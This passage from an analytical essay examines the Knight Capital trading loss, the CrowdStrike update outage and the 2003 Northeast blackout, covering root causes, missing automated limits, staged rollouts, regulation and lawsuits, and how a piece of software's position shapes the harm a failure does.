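This was a reasonable guess, because the trouble had begun on the first morning of a new program, and going back to the previous version is a standard remedy when new software misbehaves. But flagged orders were still arriving, and in the old code a "yes" flag switched on Power Peg. Uninstalling the new code therefore made the seven good servers do what the eighth was already doing. The old version had caused no trouble the week before because nobody was sending it flagged orders. To go back safely, Knight would also have had to clear the flag or stop accepting orders for the program.

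The SEC does not give the time when Knight uninstalled the code, so we cannot tell from its report how much of the damage came afterwards. The SEC is also slightly unclear about the number of orders involved. It writes in one passage that Knight received the 212 orders before the market opened, and in another that uninstalling the code caused additional incoming orders to activate Power Peg. If those orders were not among the 212, the average of 18,900 executions per order is too high, though the totals for trades and losses stay the same.

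FirstEnergy's IT staff had also applied a standard remedy to a fault they did not understand, but their warm reboot did not help, while Knight's remedy made the failure worse. Nothing suggests that Knight's staff were less competent. A team under pressure, working on a live system, is likely to blame the most recent change, and at Knight that change was the only thing keeping seven of the servers safe.

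Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The eventual loss averaged more than $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted customers' orders and cost Knight some business, but staff could have reconnected it later that day. People who haven't yet found a fault can't estimate how long it will take to fix, and the next fix they think of always seems like it might work. They need a rule, set in advance, for when to disconnect the system, and people who supervise AI agents need one too.

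### What an enforced limit would have done

The 33 Account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, the value of shares held plus the value of shares owed, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop orders. When the router stopped, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, meaning shares it owned, and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning shares it had sold without owning them and would have to buy. The gross total was about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

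A rough calculation shows how soon an enforced limit would have taken effect. Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds, so:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

$2 million ÷ $2.5 million a second ≈ 0.8 seconds

SMARS would have passed the $2 million limit in about one second, assuming that the positions grew at an even rate and the account was empty at the start. The account probably held some positions already, in which case SMARS would have passed the limit sooner. The rate may well have been lower at first, when only one server was at fault, but even at a hundredth of the average rate, SMARS would have passed the limit in less than a minute and a half.

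Knight's final loss was about 7% of its gross position, and the same share of $2 million is $140,000. The loss under the limit might have been lower, because a small position is easier to sell without moving the price, or higher if many orders were already on their way when the limit took effect, but Knight would have survived it either way.

The exact limit mattered much less than whether it worked automatically. A $2 million limit might also have stopped the router on ordinary busy days, because Knight handled a tenth of US trading and an account for unmatched trades could pass that amount for innocent reasons. But a far higher limit would still have prevented most of the loss. At the average rate, a limit of $200 million would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, with a loss of around $14 million on the same assumptions.

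Knight relied on a monitoring screen called PMON, which showed positions only after trades had taken place. It sent no automatic alerts and could not block an order. It did not display trading limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and on 1 August its reports were inaccurate. A better screen would have helped only a little. If someone had spotted the problem after thirty seconds and stopped the router instantly, Knight would still have had about $74 million in unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the average rate.

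The SEC also suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. This is probably the better control for this kind of error, because it doesn't require anyone to judge how much money is too much. If a customer orders 1,000 shares and the router has already traded 1,000, the next child order is wrong, however small it is. This check would have stopped Power Peg on each of the 212 orders as soon as it had bought or sold what the customer wanted.

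SMARS had one relevant control, which kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best price in the market. The cap did not apply to orders for the opening auction that Knight received before the market opened, which included the 212 orders. Even if it had applied, it would have let through any number of orders at ordinary prices, because it did not limit quantity.

Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down by themselves when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. The router had no similar stop, perhaps because a router is supposed only to carry out other people's decisions, whereas a trading strategy is designed to take risks. But the market treats orders from both in the same way. The SEC described consequence amplification, without using the term, when it wrote that without controls, the speed of automated trading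 can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

### Reviews that listed the controls

US law already required an automatic stop. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced what is known as the Market Access Rule, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would take the broker past a preset capital limit. According to *Market Access*, a page by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, the rule exists because electronic trading errors can do damage quickly and are hard to contain.

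Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. Staff from its compliance, business and technology departments largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop an order.

A list of existing controls doesn't show which ones are missing. To find the gap, the reviewers would have had to suppose that the router was sending orders without end, then look for whatever would stop it. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC unit that investigated the case, recommended this approach in the press release issued with the SEC's order. He said that brokers must go through every component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions" (SEC, 2013).

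Later reviews had the same weakness. Staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. The firm's description of its systems was incomplete for about a year, and reviewers spent much of their time correcting it. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake, and better wording is unlikely to have changed what happened on 1 August.

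Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it ran a weekend disaster recovery test and one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate live price quotes on the Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system to stop quoting after an execution, restricted it to market hours, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. These repairs were sensible, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders to the market, as one of them did ten months later.

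### Who paid

On 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced a pre-tax loss of about $440 million, or about $10 million a minute according to Popper (2012) in the *New York Times*. Many accounts still use the $440 million figure, but the company raised it to $461.1 million in October, the Associated Press reported, and the SEC's order puts the loss at more than $460 million.

Accounts also differ on how many orders the router sent. The SEC's press release and *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, both refer to more than 4 million orders. The SEC's order gives 4 million as the number of executions and puts the number of orders only at "millions". The counts of orders and executions can differ because one order can produce several executions or none.

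Most of Knight's trades stood. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to The TRADE, a trade magazine. Goldman Sachs fared better after an options error the following year. A group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million in return for stock they could convert into 73% of the company, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). In July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with Getco, one of those investors.

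Much of Knight's $460 million loss presumably went to the traders on the other side, so the loss to the economy as a whole was probably much smaller. The SEC found that the error gave some market participants worse prices and others better ones. The blackout, by contrast, reduced total output because factories without power could not produce anything.

The SEC's penalty was $12 million, less than 3% of the trading loss. Raghavan and Schneier argue that systems are brittle because firms do not profit in the short term from redundancy. This only partly explains Knight's failure. Knight bore most of the cost of its mistake, so it had a strong financial reason to want a working limit on its router. But that incentive did little good because nobody at the firm had imagined the failure.

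### What the rules require now

The SEC proposed Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) in March 2013 and adopted it in November 2014. The organisations it covers have had to comply since November 2015. According to TechTarget's *What is Regulation SCI (Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity)?*, they must have policies to keep their systems reliable and secure, review those systems at least once a year, take corrective action as soon as something goes wrong, and notify the SEC.

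The regulation applies to exchanges, clearing agencies, large alternative trading venues and a few similar bodies, but not to brokers as such. In 2013, when the regulation was still a proposal, WilmerHale noted the oddity that several of the SEC's complaints against Knight, including the missing second reviewer and the untested old code, resembled requirements the proposal would place on other organisations.

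In 2023 the SEC tried to close this gap by proposing to extend Reg SCI to brokers whose assets or trading activity exceeded a threshold, as WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes to Expand Reg SCI* (2023) describes. The SEC dropped the plan, along with other proposals, in its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025). The definition in force in August 2026, in *§ 242.1000 Definitions* in the eCFR, the online version of the federal rules, still leaves out brokers unless they also run a large enough trading venue or fall into another listed category.

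The gap is smaller than it looks because the Market Access Rule still applies to brokers. Regulation SCI's development and testing requirements might have made Knight's installation error less likely. The Market Access Rule requires a capital limit that blocks orders, which would have contained the error whatever its cause. Knight had the same obligation in 2012 and believed it was complying. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* still lists failure to set reasonable order limits and capital thresholds among the faults its examiners find.

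## The CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike, a security company based in Austin, Texas, sells software that runs on its customers' computers, whereas Knight's router ran on servers that Knight owned and its staff could have switched off. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike began sending its customers' computers a data file that made them crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but this did not repair the roughly 8.5 million machines that had already crashed. The outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and 911 emergency lines, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026).

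CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), published the next day, blamed a logic error and ruled out a cyberattack. Most of what outsiders know about the defect comes from the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published on 6 August. Microsoft examined crash reports and confirmed that CrowdStrike's driver had tried to read memory it should not have accessed. But outsiders have only CrowdStrike's account of how the file passed its tests, and shareholders and airline passengers had already sued when the analysis appeared. Still, the analysis is detailed, and most of its findings are unflattering to the company.

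### Why security software runs in the kernel

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, is *endpoint security* software. An endpoint is any computer on an organisation's network, such as a laptop, a server or an airport check-in terminal. Falcon installs a program called a sensor on each one. The sensor monitors what other programs do, including which processes they start and which files they write. If the activity matches a pattern typical of an attack, the sensor can raise an alert or block it.

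Part of the sensor is a kernel driver. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why many security vendors, including Microsoft, use them. Code in the kernel can observe activity across the whole system. It can load early in start-up, before malware that tries to load first, and it may process heavy network traffic faster. It is also harder to disable, even for an attacker with administrator privileges. The tradeoff is lower resilience, because a crash in the kernel stops the whole computer.

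These are good reasons to keep some code in the kernel, but weaker reasons to keep all of it there. Microsoft recommends using a small kernel component to collect data and enforce decisions, and managing updates and interpreting their content outside the kernel, where a failure is recoverable. CrowdStrike's driver interpreted its content files inside the kernel, where it crashed.

Microsoft, which sells a competing security product, published this advice eight days after the outage. CrowdStrike replied that Windows still had a long way to go before a robust product could do without a kernel driver entirely. That reply doesn't fully address the advice, since Microsoft's recommended design also keeps a driver. Neither company's account settles the harder technical question of whether a sensor can pass each event out of the kernel for checking and get an answer back fast enough to block an attack.

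### Staged code, unstaged data

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated its sensors. One was to release new sensor code in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to run the latest version or stay one or two versions behind on different parts of their fleet.

CrowdStrike used the second way to respond to new attack methods without waiting for a new version of the code. It put detection rules in data files called *channel files*, which the sensor downloaded, stored on disk, and interpreted with a component called the Content Interpreter. CrowdStrike did not release channel files in stages, and customers' version settings did not delay them. A company that kept every machine two versions behind still got the July file along with everyone else, and its machines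 crashed if that older version was 7.11 or later.

CrowdStrike stresses, correctly, that channel files are configuration data and contain no executable code. But data decides which parts of the code run, and new data can make old code follow a path it has never taken. At Knight, a yes-or-no marker in an order activated a routine that had been unused for nine years. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* notes that Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, also crashed much of its network with a configuration file in November 2025.

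Microsoft's driver certification programme didn't cover this gap. CrowdStrike tested each new sensor version under the programme with the channel files current at the time, so the tests couldn't detect problems in files written later.

### How twenty inputs passed for twenty-one

CrowdStrike made sensor version 7.11 generally available on 28 February 2024. It added a way to detect attacks that abuse *named pipes*, which programs on Windows use to pass data to one another. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote a template whose fields are the facts about a named-pipe event that a detection rule can refer to. To make a rule, analysts fill in each field with either a specific pattern to look for or a *wildcard*, which matches anything. CrowdStrike distributed the rules in Channel File 291.

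The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor code that gathered the facts supplied only 20. On a customer's machine, this is what happened:

1. A program creates a named pipe, and Windows notifies CrowdStrike's driver.
2. The driver gathers 20 facts about the event and makes a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each fact.
3. The Content Interpreter compares the facts with the rule. If the rule has a wildcard in the 21st field, the interpreter has no need to look up a 21st fact, and all is well.
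4. If the rule has a specific pattern there, the interpreter looks up the 21st address. The list has already ended, so it picks up whatever number lies next in memory.
5. It treats that number as an address and tries to read from it. The address isn't valid, and Windows halts the computer.

Just before the last step, a safeguard checked whether the address was zero, the usual mark of a missing value. The leftover number wasn't zero, so it passed. The code did not check whether the list had a 21st entry. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to cope with faulty content, but the crash report in its analysis includes a standard Windows note that the usual error-handling code cannot protect against this kind of memory fault.

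The company tested the template with 12 automated test cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. On 5 March it ran a stress test with a rule that matched any possible value, presumably because matching as often as possible loads the system heavily. It released the first live rule the same day and three more in April, and none of the four used the 21st field. All 17 tests and releases succeeded, but none could have revealed the gap.

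CrowdStrike lists the March testing and the earlier live rules among its reasons for releasing the July ones. That record was no evidence about the 21st field, although it must have looked reassuring, whereas General Electric's three million hours of running time were at least weak evidence about a rare collision.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. Before release, CrowdStrike's Content Validator had checked the rules against the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, so the rule passed. But the definition did not match the sensor, and CrowdStrike had no check that compared the two.

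The update contained a rule that called for a 21st input, but the sensor supplied only 20, as CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) explains. The company's *Executive Summary* (2024), published a day earlier, reverses this mismatch, saying that the sensor expected 20 input fields and the update provided 21. Some other summaries make the same mistake. The file followed the template's definition, and the defect had been latent in the sensor code for 142 days, whereas the reversed version suggests that someone made a malformed file in July.

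### Why so many machines crashed together

The file was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC on 19 July 2024, which Microsoft dates to 18 July because it was still evening on the US west coast. *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (Microsoft, 2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute over the 78 minutes. Microsoft acknowledged that the small percentage understates the harm, because many organisations that ran critical services used CrowdStrike.

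A machine crashed only if it had sensor version 7.11 or later and was online during those 78 minutes, when it was early afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* says the first reports came from Australia. The update missed American office laptops that were switched off for the night but reached servers and airport terminals that ran around the clock. The timing may therefore have reduced the number of crashes without doing much to protect the most important machines.

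Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of these machines first and stopped there when they crashed:

8,500,000 × 0.01 = 85,000 machines

Crashing 85,000 machines would still have been a serious incident, but 99% smaller. CrowdStrike could also have found the defect with a much smaller first stage. If a defect crashes each machine with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* machines crashes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Among 85,000 machines, a defect that crashed only one in 10,000 would have about a 99.98% chance of crashing at least one. The July file crashed a machine at its next named-pipe notification, and Windows programs create named pipes all the time, so one test computer would very probably have been enough.

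It also matters which machines get an update first. If CrowdStrike picked 85,000 machines at random, a typical customer would lose about one computer in a hundred and could keep working. If it picked them customer by customer, a few organisations would lose all their computers, and one of them could be an airline. The company also has to wait long enough between stages. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the July file. If it took that long to react to a failed first stage, starting the next stage after half an hour would still spread the crash.

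Customers would probably have lost little by getting the July file a few hours later, because its purpose was to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The best argument against releasing security updates in stages is that delay gives attackers more time, and a few hours could do real harm when an attack is already spreading. But CrowdStrike could run even an urgent update on its own computers for a few minutes first.

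### Repairing machines one at a time

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but crashed computers already had it on disk. CrowdStrike's driver loaded early in start-up, so restarting these computers could make them crash again. CrowdStrike normally corrected a bad channel file by sending a new one over the internet, but many computers crashed before they could download it.

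Fixing one machine was simple enough. Someone had to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential drivers, and delete the file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* describes. Doing this for thousands of machines was harder, especially when some were in locked cabinets or behind airport counters. Disk encryption added to the difficulty, because a technician who starts an encrypted computer in safe mode may first have to enter a recovery key unique to that machine. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported on a workaround for BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows.

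Microsoft put more than 5,000 support engineers on the recovery, released a tool to help with repairs, and worked with CrowdStrike on a faster fix for machines in its Azure cloud (Microsoft, 2024).

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Windows sensors were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before the update. ITPro mistakenly reports the first figure as the share of *affected* devices, but CrowdStrike's percentages cover all its Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If the 8.5 million crashed machines were half of the total, for example, the 3% still offline would be 510,000 machines, or 6% of those that crashed. The 99% figure effectively means full recovery, since the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

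FirstEnergy's staff could still reach and reboot their server, but CrowdStrike's channel for sending repairs was part of the software that failed. The company could send a file to millions of computers in an hour, but undoing the damage required people with physical or remote access to each machine, most of whom worked for the customers.

### Delta and the other airlines

The update disrupted several airlines, which recovered at very different speeds. Most had their systems running again within hours and their flights back to normal within a few days, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta Air Lines cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights over five days, which affected more than a million customers. United cancelled about 1,500 flights.

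ITPro reports that Delta cancelled 5,000 flights, but 7,000 is the more common figure. Delta's 7,000 and United's 1,500 add up to 8,500, so Raghavan and Schneier's early figure of nearly 7,000 cancelled flights must be too low for the whole industry.

Delta estimates its loss at more than $500 million. If it had cancelled only as many flights as United, and its costs had fallen in proportion, it would have lost about $107 million:

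$500 million × 1,500 ÷ 7,000 ≈ $107 million

By this rough estimate, nearly four-fifths of Delta's loss came from whatever made its recovery slower than United's. Delta was not necessarily at fault, because the airlines may have had different numbers of machines running CrowdStrike's software or used them for different jobs.

Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, ITPro reports. At an assumed ten minutes each, that would take almost 6,700 hours of work, or about 33 hours for 200 people working without breaks. During an outage that long, an airline's crews and aircraft end up in the wrong cities, so it has to cancel flights even after the computers work again.

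CrowdStrike and Microsoft have both said that Delta turned down their offers of help, according to Computer Weekly. If so, Delta may have prolonged its own trouble. But both companies had good reason to shift attention to their customer. To explain a gap of 5,500 flights by Delta's refusal, they would also have to give some account of how much of the recovery work they could have taken over.

### What Delta has to prove

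Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta accuses the company of gross negligence for releasing the update "without minimal testing" and without a staged rollout. Delta also claims computer trespass, alleging that CrowdStrike changed Delta's computers without Delta's knowledge or consent.

CrowdStrike's analysis supports part of the first claim. The company had tested the template in several ways, so "without minimal testing" is too strong for the whole process. But its remedies included a new requirement to test every new rule, and it concluded that such tests should run within the Content Interpreter. It seems nobody had run the July rule on a working sensor before it went out. Delta is very probably right that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error.

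In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let most of the case go ahead, noting that CrowdStrike's own president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her on the "indulgent standards" she was applying to a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if they were true. Ellerbe did not find that the allegations were true.

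CrowdStrike concedes that the update was flawed. It mostly defends itself by arguing that its contract with Delta limits the damages Delta can recover. Courts often refuse to apply such limits to gross negligence, which is probably why so much of the argument is about how bad the mistake was. Delta also claims trespass, to which CrowdStrike responds that the subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny. The trespass claim may depend largely on whether a customer that agrees to run security software has also agreed to every later change in what the software does.

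CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the annual report it filed in March 2026, says that the two sides in Delta's lawsuit were still exchanging evidence. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta, and both suits were pending in June, when the US transport department closed its investigation of the airline. The department found that Delta had given passengers prompt refunds and adequate help with their baggage.

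CrowdStrike has done better in court against people who weren't its customers. A federal judge dismissed the shareholders' suit in January 2026 because they had not plausibly shown any intent to defraud, and the shareholders did not appeal. The same judge had dismissed the passengers' suit in June 2025, holding that the federal law that deregulated airlines displaced their claims. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld that decision in May. In September a passenger asked the US Supreme Court to take the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

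### Who bore the cost

ITPro estimates the cost to affected companies at $5.4 billion, but doesn't say who made the estimate or which companies it covers, so it is best taken as a rough indication of scale. The $500 million figure comes from Delta, which is suing for damages. Neither number includes harm to patients or to people who couldn't reach 911.

CrowdStrike's share price fell by 32% in 11 days, which wiped out $25 billion of market value, according to Reuters. That figure shouldn't be added to the $5.4 billion, because it reflects what investors expected of the company's future, whereas the $5.4 billion is meant to measure losses that customers had already suffered.

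CrowdStrike's own expenses from the incident, after insurance, were $60.1 million in the financial year that ended in January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year. The total of $177.8 million is about 3% of the $5.4 billion estimate. It apparently excludes the packages that CrowdStrike offered customers to keep their business, and a defeat in the Delta case would raise it. Even so, CrowdStrike's customers have so far paid for most of its mistake, whereas Knight paid for most of its own. The fall in CrowdStrike's share price still cost its shareholders heavily, which complicates the argument that markets reward brittle systems.

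### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike began to repair its process within hours of the outage. Its analysis describes these main changes:

| Change | Timing | What it would have done in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number of inputs with the template's definition when building the sensor | In use from 27 July 2024 | Exposed the gap before version 7.11 went out |
| Test every field with a specific pattern | Done by 6 August | Crashed a test machine before version 7.11 went out |
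| Check the length of the list before reading from it | Written by 25 July, general release due by 9 August | Kept the computer running |
| Check that a rule uses no more inputs than the sensor supplies | Due by 19 August | Rejected the July file |
| Test every new rule before release | Done by 6 August | Crashed a test machine in July |
| Release rules in stages, with a wait after each | Done by 6 August | Limited the crash to the first stage |
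| Let customers choose where and when they receive new rules | Done by 6 August, with more options planned | Let cautious customers wait |

Any one of the first five measures would have prevented the outage. The checks on the number of inputs take little effort and are worth having, but they guard against a mistake that CrowdStrike is now unlikely to repeat. Testing every rule catches more kinds of error, though it depends on the test machines resembling the customers' machines. A staged release limits the damage even from a defect that nobody anticipated.

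Letting customers choose when to receive new rules has a weakness that CrowdStrike doesn't discuss. Each customer is safer if others get a new rule first, so each has a reason to wait. If most do, the early stages of a release will include few machines of the kinds that matter. Customers who wait also go without the newest protection. An airline might sensibly accept that delay for its check-in terminals but not for the laptops on which staff open e-mail.

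The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code, and began an independent review of its process from development to release.

### Moving security software out of the kernel

All of these changes leave CrowdStrike's driver in the kernel, where another memory error could still crash the computer. Microsoft can do more about that than CrowdStrike can, because Microsoft decides what software outside the kernel can monitor and block.

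In July 2024 Microsoft said it would reduce the need for kernel drivers, better protect programs outside the kernel from tampering, and give vendors guidance on releasing updates safely. It had already moved some of its own complex code out of the kernel, including the code that reads font files. That code closely resembles the code that failed at CrowdStrike, because a font file, like CrowdStrike's update, is data from elsewhere that a program has to interpret.

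SecurityWeek's *Microsoft’s Take on Kernel Access and Safe Deployment Following CrowdStrike Incident* describes a summit that Microsoft then held with security vendors, including CrowdStrike. In *LABScon24 Replay*, David Weston, who runs operating system security at Microsoft, discussed with the journalist Kim Zetter a new interface that would let security products work from outside the kernel and restrict their access to it. He said in CRN's *Microsoft OS security CVP Weston is working with competitors* that vendors in Microsoft's partner programme must also commit to testing how they would respond to an incident. This commitment could help sooner than the new interface, because a vendor can change how it releases updates without rebuilding its product.

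CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* defends kernel access partly by saying that before Windows Vista, almost all security products used several complex kernel drivers that did dangerous things, such as intercepting the kernel's internal calls. The company says it designed its product from the start to work with Microsoft's protection against such tampering. Security vendors have already given up some freedom in the kernel and stayed in business, which is a reason to think they could give up more.

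After the outage, Microsoft suggested that a 2009 commitment to the European Commission kept it from closing the Windows kernel to outside developers, as Apple had done on the Mac. Microsoft had agreed to let rival security products use the same Windows interfaces as its own. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to decide on its own security design, within competition law.

The undertaking is about equal treatment, so it would be a problem if Microsoft shut its competitors out of the kernel but kept access for its own security product, Defender. It is much less clear that the undertaking would prevent the change if Defender moved out too. Rivals have a legitimate worry, because Microsoft would be designing the interface their products depend on while competing with them. That worry justifies supervising how Microsoft makes the change, but it isn't a technical reason for every vendor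 to keep interpreting new data files in the kernel.

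## How much of the harm came from the software's position

In July 2004 NERC attributed the 2003 blackout to the decisions, actions and inaction of people and organisations, not to "inanimate events" such as the failure of the alarm processor or a tree touching a line. It added that blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose". If NERC is right, attributing the harm to the software's position seems to excuse the people in charge.

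NERC named nine causes. Five explain why FirstEnergy's operators didn't know what was happening to their grid. The company had no way to detect that its alarm program had failed. Its support staff didn't tell the operators about the failure or test the alarms after restarting the server. The operators had no other easy way to see the whole system, and nobody ran the contingency analysis. The sixth cause is the trees. The other three concern the regional coordinators. MISO relied on out-of-date information and an unfinished state estimator, and had no procedure for handling problems near its border with PJM.

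The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force sorted the causes into four groups. Three match NERC's: the operators' poor awareness, overgrown trees, and weak support from regional coordinators. The Task Force also blamed FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council for failing to understand how prone the Cleveland–Akron area was to unstable voltage. NERC listed that weakness only as a further deficiency, because it did not think voltage collapse had started the sequence. Neither list includes the alarm program's defect. The Task Force explained that it applied "cause" to failures by the organisations whose duty was to prepare for things going wrong.

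NERC defined the causes of the blackout as each necessary for it and together sufficient. The alarm failure was necessary. If the blackout required the lack of an alarm monitor, it also required the alarms to fail, because a monitor makes no difference while the alarms work. NERC left the failure out because it wanted to name those responsible, rather than because the failure was unnecessary. That is sensible for a body that writes rules, but it doesn't show how much difference the software made.

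An organisation's choices help determine its software's position. FirstEnergy chose to rely on an alarm program with no monitor and no map board. At least five of NERC's nine causes (the missing monitor, the missing overview, the unused contingency analysis and the two faults in MISO's tools) describe checks that were absent around the software, so NERC's account overlaps considerably with the claim about position.

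### Whether working alarms would have prevented the blackout

According to the Task Force, at 15:05, just before the first main line failed, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible losses, including the loss of that line. The cascade began an hour later, so working alarms would have given the operators up to an hour to act.

Grid operators could have cut off some customers. Investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have reduced the load on the Sammis–Star line from 120% of its rating to 101%, and concluded that this could have averted the blackout. That cut would have been about 22% of the area's demand that afternoon, but 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the area the blackout eventually hit.

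It is much less certain that the operators would have done it. FirstEnergy had written procedures for overloaded lines that included cutting off customers, and the Task Force says the company didn't follow them because for most of the afternoon it didn't know its grid might need them. But the company could disconnect few customers remotely, and it had never experienced a major disturbance. NERC's rules gave operators 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after losing a line. For the first line, that deadline would have been 15:35, three minutes after the second line failed. The necessary cut also grew quickly as more lines failed.

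The neighbouring company, AEP, had working alarms and contingency analysis. It identified a possible overload at about 15:33, but at 15:50 it still had no practical way to relieve the overloads across company boundaries. MISO's system received signals that FirstEnergy's breakers had opened, but its operators missed them. Operators also had little incentive to act early. An operator who prevented the blackout by cutting off a fifth of Cleveland and Akron's demand on a calm afternoon would have angered customers and had no easy way to show that the cut was necessary.

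According to *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008), many people thought operators could have prevented the blackout if they had been able to see the generators' electrical phases drifting apart. They may be right, but AEP's experience suggests that operators also need the means and authority to fix the problems they see.

The Task Force found that FirstEnergy lacked an adequate system around Cleveland and Akron for automatically cutting demand when voltage fell. Such a system would have worked without operators noticing a problem, so it might have kept the damage within northern Ohio even if the alarm program had stalled all afternoon. The blackout is therefore a weaker example of consequence amplification than it first appears. The alarm failure made the blackout more likely, but nobody can say by how much.

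### Changing one thing at a time

It is tempting to divide the harm into shares, such as 30% for the defect and 70% for the position. This does not work when the harm needed both. Removing either one would have prevented all of it, so each "explains" 100% and the shares add up to 200%. A better question is what happens if only one thing changes:

| Case | Only the defect is removed | Only the position is changed | Only the organisation acts better |
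|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | Alarms work, and operators have up to an hour to cut demand | A monitor reports the stalled alarms about 50 minutes before the first main line fails | FirstEnergy trims its trees, and the three lines stay in service |
| Knight | No loss | A $200 million limit stops the router, at a cost of about $14 million | A second technician finds the server without the new code, and there is no loss |
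| CrowdStrike | No crash | A first stage of 1% crashes about 85,000 computers, or, if the interpreter runs outside the kernel, a process fails and Windows keeps running | Someone tests the rule on one computer, and CrowdStrike never releases it |

With the same error, the change of position cuts Knight's loss to about a thirtieth and the number of computers CrowdStrike crashed to a hundredth. With the software in the same position, the size of the harm depended little on which mistake somebody had made. Any other bug that made Knight's router send orders endlessly would have cost roughly as much per minute, and any other file that immediately crashed CrowdStrike's driver would have stopped about as many machines.

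The software's position sets how much harm a given kind of failure can do, but the harm also depends on what kind of failure the mistake produces. Knight would have lost little if its eighth server had simply rejected the new orders.

Each remedy in the last column would have prevented its accident outright by fixing a specific oversight that everybody now knows about. A limit on the router would also have stopped errors that no reviewer had thought of.

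More than 100 utilities ran General Electric's alarm software, and only one had this blackout. That difference is weak evidence about how much the software's position mattered. GE said the flaw had never appeared elsewhere, so the other utilities' experience doesn't show what a stalled alarm program would have done in their control rooms.

FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, in the same control room, without causing a blackout. The company told investigators that those failures were of another type, but they also left operators without alarms. The software's position was therefore not enough to cause a disaster on its own; the alarms also had to fail on an afternoon when trees were knocking out lines.

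The server crashes on 14 August also stopped the program that automatically adjusted power stations to match demand. It was down for 14 minutes, during part of which a backup controller took over, and later for another 13. The Task Force found no apparent effect on the blackout. The two programs failed on the same computers with very different consequences, although the comparison is rough because the alarms were out for much longer.

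### Four explanations of such accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties make some accidents inevitable. One is *complexity*, meaning that parts of a system interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily understand. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. Perrow also warned that safety devices and backups can make matters worse by adding interactions of their own.

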